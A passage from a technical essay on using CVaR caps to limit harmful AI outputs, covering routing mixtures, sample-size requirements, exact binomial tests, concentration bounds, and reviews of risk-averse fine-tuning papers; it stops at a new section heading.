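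Experiments on related problems show that small samples can produce solutions that violate the true constraints. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) uses sampled CVaR constraints to enforce a limit on the probability of violation, dividing the permitted risk among the rows of the constraint. In one family of problems at α = 0.99, with 1,000 scenarios, all the solutions for small instances met the true probability limit, but only 85% did for medium instances and 35% for large ones. With 10,000 scenarios, all the solutions met it. The paper attributes the failures to small samples, which leave only one or two scenarios in each row's tail. Because a CVaR cap implies the matching probability limit, a solution that fails the probability limit must also break at least one of the true CVaR caps.

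*The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) considers an even smaller tail, where the required violation probability is below 1/N. Without further assumptions about the distribution, N draws cannot identify a decision that meets this requirement. Yet SAA is prone to estimate the violation probability as zero and declare the decision feasible at least half the time. This is consistent with the convergence theorem, which holds α fixed as N goes to infinity and does not cover samples too small to reach the tail.

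Repeating the whole procedure, with a new sample and a new allocation each time, adds a further risk. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* distinguishes the CVaR of a fixed decision, which SAA estimates, from the CVaR of losses pooled across many independent deployments, each with its own sample. The pooled losses include those from samples that happened to lead to overly risky allocations. Their CVaR is never below the average of the separate CVaRs, because CVaR is a minimum over t, and using a single t for the pool cannot give a lower value than choosing t separately for each deployment and averaging the results. So even if the breaches and shortfalls in the Gaussian example cancelled out, with an average true CVaR of 100, the CVaR of the pooled losses would be at least 100 and generally somewhat higher.

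## From insurance portfolios to AI outputs

In the capped allocation problem, the insurer chooses how much of each business line to hold, and each draw is one year of results. To use the same theorems, an AI developer has to define the allocation and the draw. The closest match to an insurer is a developer that runs several models and decides how much traffic each one gets. A draw can then be a single output or a whole day of use, and the mathematics depends on which is chosen.

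Suppose a draw is one output, and a router sends each request at random to one of several systems, choosing system i with probability wᵢ. Each output comes from exactly one system, so the losses of the whole service follow a mixture of the separate distributions:

$$F_w=\sum_i w_iF_i.$$

Samples are plentiful because the developer can generate as many test outputs as it can grade. But the insurer's loss, −γᵀX, adds up the results of every line each year, so a good year in one line can offset a bad year in another. Under routing, nothing offsets a harmful output, because the harmless outputs of the other systems go to other people.

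If a draw is a day of use, the sum is the right form. Let γᵢ be the number of requests, in millions, that system i handles, and let Hᵢ be the harm it causes per million requests that day. The day's total harm is ΣγᵢHᵢ, which is −γᵀX with harm counted as a negative return. The sum fits AI systems slightly less exactly than it fits insurance. The reinsurers that Lelong and colleagues describe adjust their portfolios by taking larger or smaller shares of a line, and a 20% share gives exactly a fifth of the line's result. A system that handles twice as many requests causes twice the harm only on average, because chance affects each request separately. The sum is still a good approximation if most of the variation comes from something that affects all of the day's requests, such as a faulty update or a newly published attack.

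Measuring losses by the day gives a developer few samples. At α = 0.999, the sample CVaR equals the loss on the worst recorded day until the record exceeds 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, and few developers keep the same models in service that long. Insurers have too few years of data for the same reason, so they simulate more. A developer could simulate days only with a trustworthy model of how users and attackers behave.

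The two units also measure different risks. At the cap of one harmful output in 10,000, a service that produces a billion outputs a day produces 100,000 harmful ones a day. A second service of the same size could cause no harm on 999 days out of 1,000 and produce 100 million harmful outputs on the remaining day. Both services have the same long-run harm rate, so both have a CVaR of 0.1 per output. Measured per day at the same α, the CVaR is 100,000 harmful outputs for the first service and 100 million for the second. A cap on the per-output CVaR therefore doesn't limit how much harm can occur in a single day.

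### Routing can break a cap that every system meets

For system i, write hᵢ(t) = t + E[(Lᵢ−t)₊]/(1−α) for the expression whose minimum is its CVaR. Expectations under a mixture are weighted averages, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(F_w)=\min_t\sum_i w_i h_i(t)\;\ge\;\sum_i w_i\min_t h_i(t)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(F_i).$$

As with losses pooled across deployments, a single threshold for all the systems cannot do better than a separate one for each. CVaR is therefore concave in the routing shares, even though it is convex in the loss. Mixing portfolios gives a CVaR at or below the average of their separate CVaRs, but routing traffic across several systems gives one at or above the average for those systems.

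Take α = 0.9 and K = 0.4. System A loses 0.4 on every output, so its CVaR is 0.4. System B loses 1 on 4% of its outputs and nothing on the rest, so its CVaR is 0.04/0.1 = 0.4. Both systems meet the cap. If the router sends half the requests to each, 2% of all outputs lose 1 and 50% lose 0.4. The worst tenth then consists of the 2% that lose 1 and another 8% that lose 0.4, and its average is

$$\frac{0.02\times1+0.08\times0.4}{0.1}=0.52.$$

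By contrast, a portfolio split equally between the same two losses has a loss of 0.7 in 4% of cases and 0.2 in the rest. The average of its worst tenth is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, which still meets the cap.

| Share of A | CVaR with routing | CVaR of the portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1/16 | 0.625 | 0.40 |
| 1/2 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 9/10 | 0.424 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The worst split sends only one request in sixteen to A, even though A's loss never exceeds 0.4. When B handles every request, harmful outputs are so rare that most of the worst tenth are harmless. Sending a small share of requests to A replaces all of the harmless outputs in that tenth with losses of 0.4 and keeps nearly all of B's losses of 1.

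The running example avoids this problem. When harm is binary and every system's harm rate is below the tail fraction, the CVaR of the mixture is Σwᵢpᵢ/(1−α), which is linear in the shares, so a mixture of systems that each meet the cap also meets it. Linearity also lets a developer include a system that exceeds the cap. If a useful system causes harm in 3 outputs out of 10,000 and another never does, sending a third of the requests to the first brings the service exactly to the cap. This may not be acceptable if the router assigns people, rather than single requests, to systems, because a third of the users then face three times the permitted harm rate. If the router assigns requests by topic or difficulty, each system's losses depend on which requests it receives, so the developer can't predict the mixture's CVaR by testing each system separately on the same prompts.

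For graded harm, the permitted routing shares need not form a convex set. In the example with A and B, the developer may send all traffic to either system but may not split it between them. A solver that assumes convexity can therefore fail. For any fixed threshold t, though, the constraint Σwᵢhᵢ(t) ≤ K is linear in the shares, so with a handful of systems the developer can easily try a fine grid of thresholds, solve a linear program at each, and keep the best answer.

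### The theorem's assumptions, compared one by one

The convergence and rate theorems of Lelong and colleagues rest on assumptions that suit insurance well. The table shows whether those assumptions also hold when an AI developer chooses how to route requests or trains the weights of a neural network. In both cases, a draw is one output, with harm graded on a bounded scale.

| Assumption | Insurance lines | Routing shares | Network weights |
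|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from one distribution | Holds in simulation | Possible in a test, doubtful in use | Possible in a test, doubtful in use |
| Closed, bounded set of choices | Holds | Holds | Holds only if the developer sets limits |
| Objective continuous and convex (P1) | Holds | Holds for an average loss | Fails |
| CVaR convex in the choice | Holds | Fails in general | Fails |
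| Finite means and variances (P2, P6, P7) | Depends on the tails | Holds | Holds |
| Losses have a density (P3) | Usually holds | Fails | Fails |
| The cap binds (P4) | Holds if capital is the limit | Holds if the most useful mix breaks the cap | Holds if the most useful model breaks the cap |
| No gaps between possible losses (P5) | Usually holds | Fails | Fails |
| Small changes in the choice change the loss little (P8) | Holds | Holds | Fails for a single output |
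| Expected loss is differentiable (P9) | Holds | Holds | Usually holds |

Part of the theory still holds for routing. The uniform law of large numbers doesn't need convexity, so the sample CVaR still converges to the true CVaR for all routing shares at once. The next step of the proof moves the optimum slightly towards a safer choice and relies on convexity to show that the result meets the cap. This step fails for routing because a mixture of two compliant systems can break the cap.

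Training is much further from meeting the theorem's conditions. The loss is not convex in the weights, so gradient descent may stop at a suboptimal point. The grade of a single output can also jump, because even with the prompt and random seed fixed, a tiny change in one weight can change a word early in the answer, after which the model may comply with a request it would have refused. The average harm over all random seeds changes smoothly, but the theorem requires smoothness in each draw as well. The theorem also assumes that the sample grows while the number of choices stays fixed. That is reasonable for five business lines and millions of simulated years, but not for a billion weights and a few thousand graded outputs.

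P3 and P5 fail because grades are atoms. Lelong and colleagues defend P5 on the ground that adding up losses across business lines smooths out the gaps, but a single output is not a sum of many losses. If harm is binary and p equals 1−α exactly, then for every t between 0 and 1,

$$t+\frac{p(1-t)}{1-\alpha}=t+(1-t)=1,$$

so every such t is a minimiser. The CVaR itself is still 1, but its estimate no longer has a normal limit. In a million outputs at α = 0.999, the expected number of harmful ones is 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. A sample with 1,000 or more gives a CVaR of exactly 1, and a sample with fewer gives something lower. The error is therefore zero in about half of samples and negative in the rest, with an average of about −0.013. The more general limit theorem that Lelong and colleagues state, which allows several solutions, covers this case, and the limit it gives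 is the smaller of zero and a normal variable.

This failure can occur only when the fraction of outputs above some grade happens to be exactly 1−α. A system at the running example's cap has a harm rate one-tenth of 1−α, so its minimising threshold is unique. A finer scale has more grades at which the failure could occur. Atoms can also leave the best routing shares undetermined, for example when two systems are equally useful and equally harmful.

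### What a bounded score leaves out

Finite variance is the only condition that AI outputs meet more easily than insurance losses do, and only because the scale stops at 1. Insurance losses in money have no such ceiling, so the heavy-tailed lines needed many more draws. The ceiling makes the estimate easier to compute by removing the differences among the worst harms. If the scale gives the once-in-a-million output described earlier, with a loss of 1,000, the same score as an insult, that output adds only 0.001 to the CVaR instead of 1.

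Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) ran into this ceiling in *Beyond Average Safety*, where they compared ways of fine-tuning a model without making it less safe. A classifier estimated the probability that each response was harmful. They could compare the methods at the 90th percentile of this probability for their two Qwen models, but had to use the median for Llama-3.1-8B because the higher percentiles were close to 1 under every method.

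The scores are also only a proxy for harm. Most come from another model, and small grading errors matter a lot when harmful outputs are rare. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000 would give a perfectly safe system a CVaR of 1. A grader that raises no false alarms but misses half the harmful outputs would make a system with twice the permitted harm rate appear to be exactly at the cap. More samples don't correct either error, so the developer has to calibrate the grader against human judgements.

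### Tail terms in language-model training

Since 2024, several research groups have built CVaR or a similar tail term into language model training. They all report safer behaviour on test prompts, but none proves a limit on the harm the trained model will cause on new data.

Most of these methods modify reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score highly under a reward model fitted to human preferences. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) changes which outputs the model learns from. The method generates and scores a batch of outputs. At first it updates the model on the whole batch, so that the model also trains on good answers, and then it gradually narrows to a chosen fraction with the lowest scores. The work was presented at NeurIPS in 2024 and used the small models GPT-2 and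 GPT-J.

One of their tasks was to continue a film review in a positive tone. On the most negative openings among 5,000 test prompts, GPT-2 had an average sentiment score of −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. The last two figures are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51, so the ranking is plausible but the size of the gain is uncertain. The risk-averse version also beat ordinary RLHF on two tasks that measured toxicity, by several times the spread between runs. These "tail" scores average all outputs on the hardest prompts rather than only the worst outputs, so they do not estimate a CVaR of the outputs. Chaudhary and colleagues also used a wide tail in training, testing worst fractions from 20% to 40%. At a tail fraction of 0.1%, training would learn from only one output in a batch of 1,000.

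Later methods compute the tail separately for each prompt or each word, and neither matches the CVaR of all outputs pooled together. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* takes the CVaR of the responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. Because CVaR is concave under mixing, this average cannot exceed the pooled CVaR and can be far lower. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always produces harm and the others never do. At α = 0.999, the average of the per-prompt CVaRs is 0.001, but the pooled CVaR is 1. A model could therefore score very well on the training objective and still exceed the cap tenfold.

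The method trains a single model that takes the desired tail fraction as an input. The main experiments trained Pythia-70M, a very small model, at tail fractions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and tested it at the values in between. On a task covering 19 categories of harm, where safer responses score higher, the average over the worst 20% rose from −2.83 in the untrained model to 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a specialised model trained only for that tail fraction. Because the scoring model had also guided the training, the experimenters asked a separate language model to compare responses. It rated both trained models far above the untrained one, but preferred the specialised model to the single model in 56% of cases, a clearer gap than the difference in scores.

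The paper proves that its training procedure approaches a stationary point, and that performance at an untrained tail fraction falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2Lh. Here ε is the shortfall at the trained fractions, h is the largest spacing between them, and the constant L limits how quickly performance changes with the tail fraction. The bound extends the result to new tail fractions between 10% and 90%, but it doesn't show how large ε is or how far a score on a finite set of prompts may be from its true value.

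*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) applies a risk measure at every token, the word or part of a word that a model generates in one step. A CVaR nested in this way can be much stricter than the CVaR of the finished response. Suppose harm requires two wrong steps, each with an independent probability of 0.1, and the tail fraction is also 0.1. The finished response is harmful with probability 0.01, so its CVaR is 0.1. The nested calculation assigns a value of 1 to the position after the first wrong step, because a second wrong step has probability 0.1 and fills the whole tail. The first wrong step also has probability 0.1, so the whole response gets a value of 1 as well.

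Zhang and colleagues trained on about 27,000 pairs of responses, first for helpfulness and then for safety. They tested safety on 83 adversarial prompts, with the language model DeepSeek-R1 as grader, and reported safer responses than earlier methods gave. On R-Judge, a benchmark of 569 multi-turn interactions, a Llama model trained with the CVaR version flagged 81% of the unsafe interactions and cleared 49% of the safe ones. A similar method without the risk term flagged 83% but cleared only 23%. This is an improvement in recognising danger, but R-Judge doesn't measure how often the model itself causes harm. Under their theorem, each training step respects the safety limit if the calculation uses exact values of the learned cost, so the theorem gives no bound for new prompts or for errors in that cost.

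One variant averages the weights of a helpful model and a more cautious one. This resembles a portfolio, but the averaged network may give answers that neither original model would give. Its losses are neither a mixture nor a weighted sum of the original models' losses, so neither the concavity result nor the convexity result bounds its CVaR.

Two further methods place the tail term in a constraint, as a cap does. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) requires the trained model's harm scores to improve on those of a reference model across the whole distribution, and can give the tail extra weight. The baseline, Safe RLHF, limits only the average harm score. On Qwen2.5-3B, the version with CVaR weighting gave safe responses to 97% of test prompts, against 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference model. Its average harm score was worse than that of Safe RLHF,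 but its tail was better, as intended.

The model that judged these responses had also supplied the harm scores for training. When Chittepu and colleagues switched to new adversarial prompts and an independent judge, GPT-4o-mini, the CVaR version won 29% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, tied 47% and lost 25%. The win and loss rates each varied by about 7 percentage points between training runs, so this test shows no clear advantage. Their theoretical result also limits CVaR only relative to a reference model. If the new model is at least as safe as the reference at every point of the distribution, and the weighted improvement is at least κ, its CVaR is at least κ lower. To turn this into a cap, the developer would need to know the reference model's true CVaR.

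Entesari and Fazlyab constrain the rate at which fine-tuning damages safe behaviour. They take 5,000 prompts with safe answers and measure how much less likely each answer becomes, as a fall in its log-probability. No more than 5% of the answers may fall by more than 0.1. Because a count of violations has no useful gradient, they replace it with a ramp, and with their settings the condition becomes

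$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\Delta_i)_+\le0.005,$$

where Δᵢ is the fall for answer i. Setting t = 0 in the CVaR formula shows that this condition implies a CVaR of at most 0.005/0.05 = 0.1 at α = 0.95. The method therefore enforces a sample CVaR cap on the damage, in the way that Nemirovski and Shapiro's work on probability constraints would suggest.

To test it, Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples, half from a sentiment task and half harmful prompt-response pairs. They then counted the models' harmful responses to 700 new harmful prompts.

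| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The constraint kept all three models at about their starting level on prompts not used in training. But it can reduce performance. On school mathematics problems, the smaller Qwen model reached 27% accuracy with the constraint and 63% without it, which also suggests that a cap would bind in practice. The mathematical guarantee covers only the 5,000 fixed examples, and only if the algorithm computes the constraint and its gradient exactly. Training instead estimates both from small random batches, so Entesari and Fazlyab warn that sampling noise can cause violations of the constraint, and propose a safety margin to make this less likely.

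Keeping damage near zero also leaves any initial harm in place. Even the best rate in the table, 34%, is thousands of times higher than the cap of one in 10,000, though the test used only harmful requests. In ordinary use, a model with that rate would meet the cap only if at most about one in 3,400 requests were harmful and its outputs to all other requests were harmless.

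## How many outputs it takes to test one fixed system

The developer has to test the finished model however it was trained. The easiest case is a single fixed system, with outputs drawn independently from the distribution that matters and a grader that makes no mistakes. Even then, it takes tens of thousands of outputs to show that a system meets the cap of one harmful output in 10,000. For a system with half that rate of harmful outputs to pass reliably, the test needs hundreds of thousands.

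### The precision of the sample CVaR

A tester who computes a sample CVaR estimates two things at once: the VaR, and the average excess of the losses above it. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, split the error accordingly. The main part is

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(L_i-\mathrm{VaR})_+-E[(L-\mathrm{VaR})_+]\right],$$

which is the error that would remain if the tester knew the true VaR. The rest comes from having to estimate the VaR. For a well-behaved continuous loss it is roughly the error in the VaR times the error in the fraction of cases beyond it. Each of those shrinks like 1/√N, so their product shrinks like 1/N and soon stops mattering. For large N, then,

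$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\bigr)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl((L-\mathrm{VaR})_+\bigr)}{(1-\alpha)^2N}.$$

Only a fraction 1−α of cases have any excess at all. If m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the excess among those cases, the numerator equals (1−α)(s² + αm²), and the variance becomes

$$\frac{s^2+\alpha m^2}{N(1-\alpha)}.$$

The variance of the CVaR estimate has the same form as the variance of an average of N(1−α) independent numbers. The effective sample is therefore the worst cases, and the other outputs do little more than show where the tail begins. At α = 0.999, a test with 10,000 outputs is about as precise as an average of ten independent numbers.

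The CVaR is harder to estimate when harm is binary, because harmful outputs fill only part of the tail. With a VaR of zero, the variance of the sample CVaR is p(1−p)/((1−α)²N). Taking the square root and dividing by the CVaR, p/(1−α), gives a relative error of about 1/√(Np), which depends only on the expected number of harmful outputs. For a system at the cap, 10,000 outputs contain one harmful output on average, so the sample CVaR has a mean and a standard deviation of 0.1. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the CVaR takes a million outputs.

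### How often the plug-in check gives the wrong answer

With so few harmful outputs, a normal approximation is useless, but the exact probabilities are easy to find. The number of harmful outputs among N independent ones follows a binomial distribution. When harm is rare, this is very close to a Poisson distribution with mean Np, which gives k harmful outputs with probability

$$e^{-Np}\,\frac{(Np)^k}{k!}.$$

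The plug-in check passes a system when the number of harmful outputs, k, in a sample of N is at most N/10,000. A system at twice the cap produces two harmful outputs per 10,000 on average. In a sample of 1,000, it averages 0.2 harmful outputs and passes only if there are none, which has probability e^(−0.2), or 82%. In a sample of 10,000, it averages 2 and passes if there is at most one, which has probability e^(−2)(1 + 2), or 41%. The same calculation for other harm rates gives the following chances of passing.

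| True harm rate | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the cap | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| At the cap | 90% | 74% | 58% |
| Twice the cap | 82% | 41% | 1% |
| Five times the cap | 61% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| Ten times the cap | 37% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At N = 1,000 the check is very weak, since a system at ten times the cap still has a better than one-in-three chance of passing. Testing fewer outputs makes passing easier, so a developer who wants to pass has an incentive to test as few as possible. With 100 outputs, a system at twice the cap passes 98% of the time.

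The whole-number threshold also causes unwanted jumps in the chance of passing. With 9,999 outputs, a single harmful one means a fail, and a system at twice the cap passes 14% of the time. Adding one more output raises the permitted number of harmful outputs from zero to one, and the same system then passes 41% of the time.

### The exact binomial test

A better test rejects the system unless the sample gives strong evidence that its rate of harmful outputs is below the cap. The tester calculates how likely a sample with so few harmful outputs would be if the true rate were exactly at the cap, and accepts the system only if that probability is 5% or less. Such a sample is even less likely if the true rate is above the cap, so a system that breaks the cap has at most a 5% chance of passing.

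The smallest such test allows no harmful outputs. A system at the cap produces N harmless outputs in a row with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^N, so the tester needs

$$N\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1/10{,}000)}\approx 29{,}956.$$

By the statistical rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p cases with no failures.

However, the test rejects many good systems. A system with a harm rate of half the cap should pass, but it produces an average of 1.5 harmful outputs in a sample of this size and passes only 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system would need a harm rate of about one in 585,000, nearly sixty times below the cap. Using a larger sample and allowing a few harmful outputs lets more good systems pass, while keeping the chance of passing a system at the cap to 5%.

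| Harmful outputs allowed | Outputs needed | Chance of passing at half the cap | Chance of passing at a tenth of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | about 105,000 | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | about 170,000 | 77% | over 99% |
| 22 | about 314,000 | 95% | over 99% |

If a system's tail risk is far below the cap, 50,000 outputs can be enough to test it. Distinguishing a system at half the cap from one at the cap, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes more than 300,000.

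The tester has to fix the number of outputs and the permitted number of failures in advance. Suppose a tester runs the zero-failure test, finds one harmful output, and decides to extend the sample to 47,400, where one is allowed. A system at the cap passes the first stage 5% of the time. Another 15% of the time it produces exactly one harmful output in that stage, and it then has a 17% chance of producing none in the extra 17,400 or so. Extending the sample therefore raises the error rate from 5% to 7.6%.

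The 95% means that few non-compliant systems pass, not that 95% of the systems that pass are compliant. If most of the systems developers submit are slightly above the cap, a large share of those that pass may still be above it.

### Bounds for graded harm on a limited scale

When harm has degrees, counting harmful outputs is no longer enough. The tester needs a concentration bound, which limits the probability that the sample CVaR from N outputs differs from the true CVaR by more than a stated margin.

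*Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk* (Brown, 2007) gave the first bounds of this kind for CVaR, for continuous losses with a known minimum and maximum. The true CVaR exceeds the sample CVaR by at most a margin that scales with the range of the loss divided by √(N(1−α)), consistent with the variance formula. Brown's bound in the opposite direction depended less favourably on the tail fraction. *Deviation inequalities for an estimator of the conditional value-at-risk* (Wang and Gao, 2010) improved that dependence, but still required losses to be bounded on both sides.

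Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, dropped the continuity condition, so their bounds also cover grades with atoms. The idea is to replace the sample by a more pessimistic distribution. A standard inequality, due to Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, guarantees with probability 1−δ that at every loss level at once, the true fraction of cases above that level is at most the sample fraction plus

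$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

So the tester moves a fraction ε of the probability from the smallest losses in the sample to the largest possible loss, then computes the CVaR of the result. The true CVaR can exceed this value only if the inequality fails. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) extends the approach to other substitute distributions. It recovers the 2019 bounds as a special case and describes them as state of the art.

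The construction needs an upper limit on the loss. The published paper stated that the upper bound on CVaR did not depend on this limit. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrected the statement to say that the bound depends on the upper limit of the loss but not on the lower limit. The mistake would have been serious for a cap on harm, because without an upper limit, any sample is compatible with a harm so rare that the tester missed it and so large that it dominates the CVaR.

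In experiments, Thomas and Learned-Miller found their bounds tighter than Brown's in most cases. But their upper margin grows like 1/(1−α), while Brown's grows like 1/√(1−α). When the tail fraction is one in a thousand, this makes their margin about 32 times larger, ignoring constants. In the running example, if a sample contains no harmful outputs, the pessimistic distribution assigns loss 1 to a fraction ε of outputs, so its CVaR is ε/0.001. Keeping that within 0.1 requires ε ≤ 1/10,000, which at 95% confidence takes a sample of about 150 million outputs, whereas the exact test reached the same conclusion with 30,000.

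The inequality is wasteful here because it allows the same error ε everywhere, including the middle of the distribution, where sampling errors are largest. Far out in the tail they are much smaller, since the estimate of a rare event's frequency has a standard deviation of only √(p/N). A theorem in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) takes advantage of this. For independent losses between 0 and 1, with C for the true CVaR and Ĉ for the sample CVaR, it gives, with probability at least 1−2δ,

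$$C-\widehat C\le\max\left\{\sqrt{\tfrac{12}{5}\,C\,y},\;3y\right\}+C\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{y}{2}}+\tfrac{y}{3}\right),\qquad y=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N(1-\alpha)}.$$

The right side of the bound contains the true CVaR, C, where earlier bounds had the full range of the loss, so the margin is small when C is small. The paper notes that this makes the bound hard to compute, because C is unknown. An evaluator can still check a cap by setting C equal to it and finding the N at which a given sample result would contradict the inequality. With no harmful outputs in the sample, K = 0.1 and 95% confidence, N is about 127,000. That is four times as many outputs as the exact test needs, which is reasonable for a theorem that covers every graded scale from 0 to 1.

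### Losses without an upper limit

If the loss has no ceiling, the tester has to assume something about how fast its tail falls. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) covers sub-Gaussian losses, whose tails fall at least as fast as a normal distribution's, and sub-exponential losses, whose tails may fall as slowly as an exponential. For both, it shows that the probability of the sample CVaR exceeding the true CVaR by more than a margin ε falls exponentially in N. This limits how often a good system looks bad. A cap has more use for a bound on how often the sample CVaR falls below the true one, because the danger is that a bad system passes the test.

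Prashanth and colleagues cover both directions. For light tails, a class that includes sub-exponential losses, the probability of an error larger than ε in either direction is at most

$$6\exp\left(-\frac{c\,N\varepsilon^2(1-\alpha)^2}{2(\sigma^2+\mathrm{VaR}^2)}\right)$$

when ε is not too large, and σ is a parameter of the tail. The constant c depends on the loss distribution, in part through its density near the VaR. A tester who doesn't know that distribution cannot turn the formula into a number, so the theorem establishes a rate of convergence and does not certify a particular system.

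Both papers also assume that the loss is continuous with a strictly increasing distribution function. Binary harm violates this assumption, as does any other scale with atoms. The proofs need it to estimate the VaR, because if the density near the VaR is positive, a small error in the estimated probabilities can move the VaR only a little.

When harm is rarer than the tail fraction, CVaR is a rescaled mean, so the tester can avoid the problem by bounding the mean.

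For heavier tails, Prashanth and colleagues assume only that E|L|^q is below a known number u, for some q between 1 and 2. The ordinary sample CVaR is then fragile, since one enormous loss can dominate it. They replace it with a truncated estimator,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}^{\,\mathrm{tr}}_\alpha=\frac{1}{N(1-\alpha)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_i\,\mathbf 1\{\widehat{\mathrm{VaR}}\le L_i\le B_i\},\qquad B_i=\left(\frac{u\,i}{\ln(1/\delta)}\right)^{1/q},$$

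which adds up the losses above the estimated VaR but drops any that exceed a limit B_i. The limit grows with the position i in the sample, so a very large loss counts only if it turns up late. In exchange, the probability of an error above ε is at most

$$8\exp\left(-c\,N\bigl((1-\alpha)\varepsilon\bigr)^{q/(q-1)}\right),$$

which still falls exponentially in N.

The truncation can discard the most harmful outputs. With u = 1, q = 1.5 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.5 for the first output, 48 for the thousandth and 4,800 for the millionth. The once-in-a-million output from the earlier example has a loss of 1,000 and alone adds 1 to the CVaR, yet the estimator discards it if it appears among the first 95,000 or so outputs. The theorem remains valid because its error margin allows for such omissions, but a safety team should not discard the worst output it has ever seen. The sample also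 cannot confirm the bound u, which is an assumption about losses too rare for the sample to contain.

### Heavy tails slow everything down

The slowdown has a simple form. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume a non-negative loss with E[L^(1+λ)] ≤ M for some λ between 0 and 1. For one fixed system, with probability at least 1−δ,

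$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le\frac{2M^{1/(1+\lambda)}}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{N}\right)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}.$$

The error falls as N^(−λ/(1+λ)), the same rate that the truncated estimator achieves when q = 1+λ. At λ = 1, where the variance is finite, this is the square-root rate. As λ falls below 1, the number of outputs needed for each extra digit of accuracy grows quickly.

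| λ | Error shrinks like | Data needed for a tenfold gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N^(−1/2) | 100 times as much |
| 0.5 | N^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as much |
| 0.25 | N^(−1/5) | 100,000 times as much |
| 0.1 | N^(−1/11) | 100 billion times as much |

As stated, this theorem again limits only overestimates, but underestimates of the same order are unavoidable. For example, a system might be harmless except for one rare failure, which has probability 1/N and a loss of (MN)^(1/(1+λ)). The moment E[L^(1+λ)] is exactly M, so the assumption holds. The failure adds M^(1/(1+λ)) N^(−λ/(1+λ)) to the mean, and dividing by 1−α gives its effect on the CVaR, which matches the bound apart from constants. Yet with probability (1−1/N)^N, or about 37%, a sample of N outputs contains no failures, and no estimator can then distinguish the system from a harmless one.

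Mulumudi and colleagues prove that this rate is also minimax optimal for choosing a decision from a class of candidates, meaning that no method can beat it across all distributions that satisfy the moment condition.

The slow rates become a concern when the developer measures harm without a ceiling, for example in money, injuries or people affected.

### When one observation changes the decision

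Mulumudi and colleagues also ask whether a single observation can change which of two decisions has the lower sample CVaR, even when the true CVaRs differ by a fixed amount. They construct an example in which it can, with probability at least

$$c\,\frac{N^{-\lambda}}{(\ln N)^2}.$$

In the example, a quantity Z is usually zero and otherwise comes from a heavy-tailed distribution. Decision A has loss Z. Decision B loses slightly more than A when Z is positive, except when Z is between N and 2N, where B loses much less. Values in that range are so rare that A is truly better. But if the sample contains exactly one of them, B looks better, because the reduction in loss there outweighs B's small extra losses on the other observations. If that one observation were replaced with a zero, A would look better again.

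The paper overstates this result by calling it an "intrinsic" instability of CVaR decisions under heavy tails. The window moves as N grows, so the losses change with the sample size, and the example doesn't show that a fixed pair of decisions stays unstable as data accumulate. The probability is also small. With λ = 0.5, the factor multiplying c is about 1 in 8,500 at N = 10,000 and 1 in 190,000 at N = 1,000,000. The paper shows that, up to logarithmic factors, the probability can't be much larger when the true gap is fixed.

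The example also doesn't distinguish CVaR from an ordinary average, although the paper contrasts the two. Z is zero often enough that the CVaR of each decision is its mean divided by the tail fraction, so someone minimising the average loss would switch between A and B on the same samples.

The plug-in check is far more fragile, even without a heavy tail. With 10,000 outputs from a system at twice the cap, the sample contains exactly one harmful output 27% of the time and exactly two another 27%. The check passes a sample with one and fails a sample with two, so changing a single output could reverse the verdict in more than half of all samples. With 100,000 outputs, that is true of fewer than 2% of samples.

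### Rates that testers measure now

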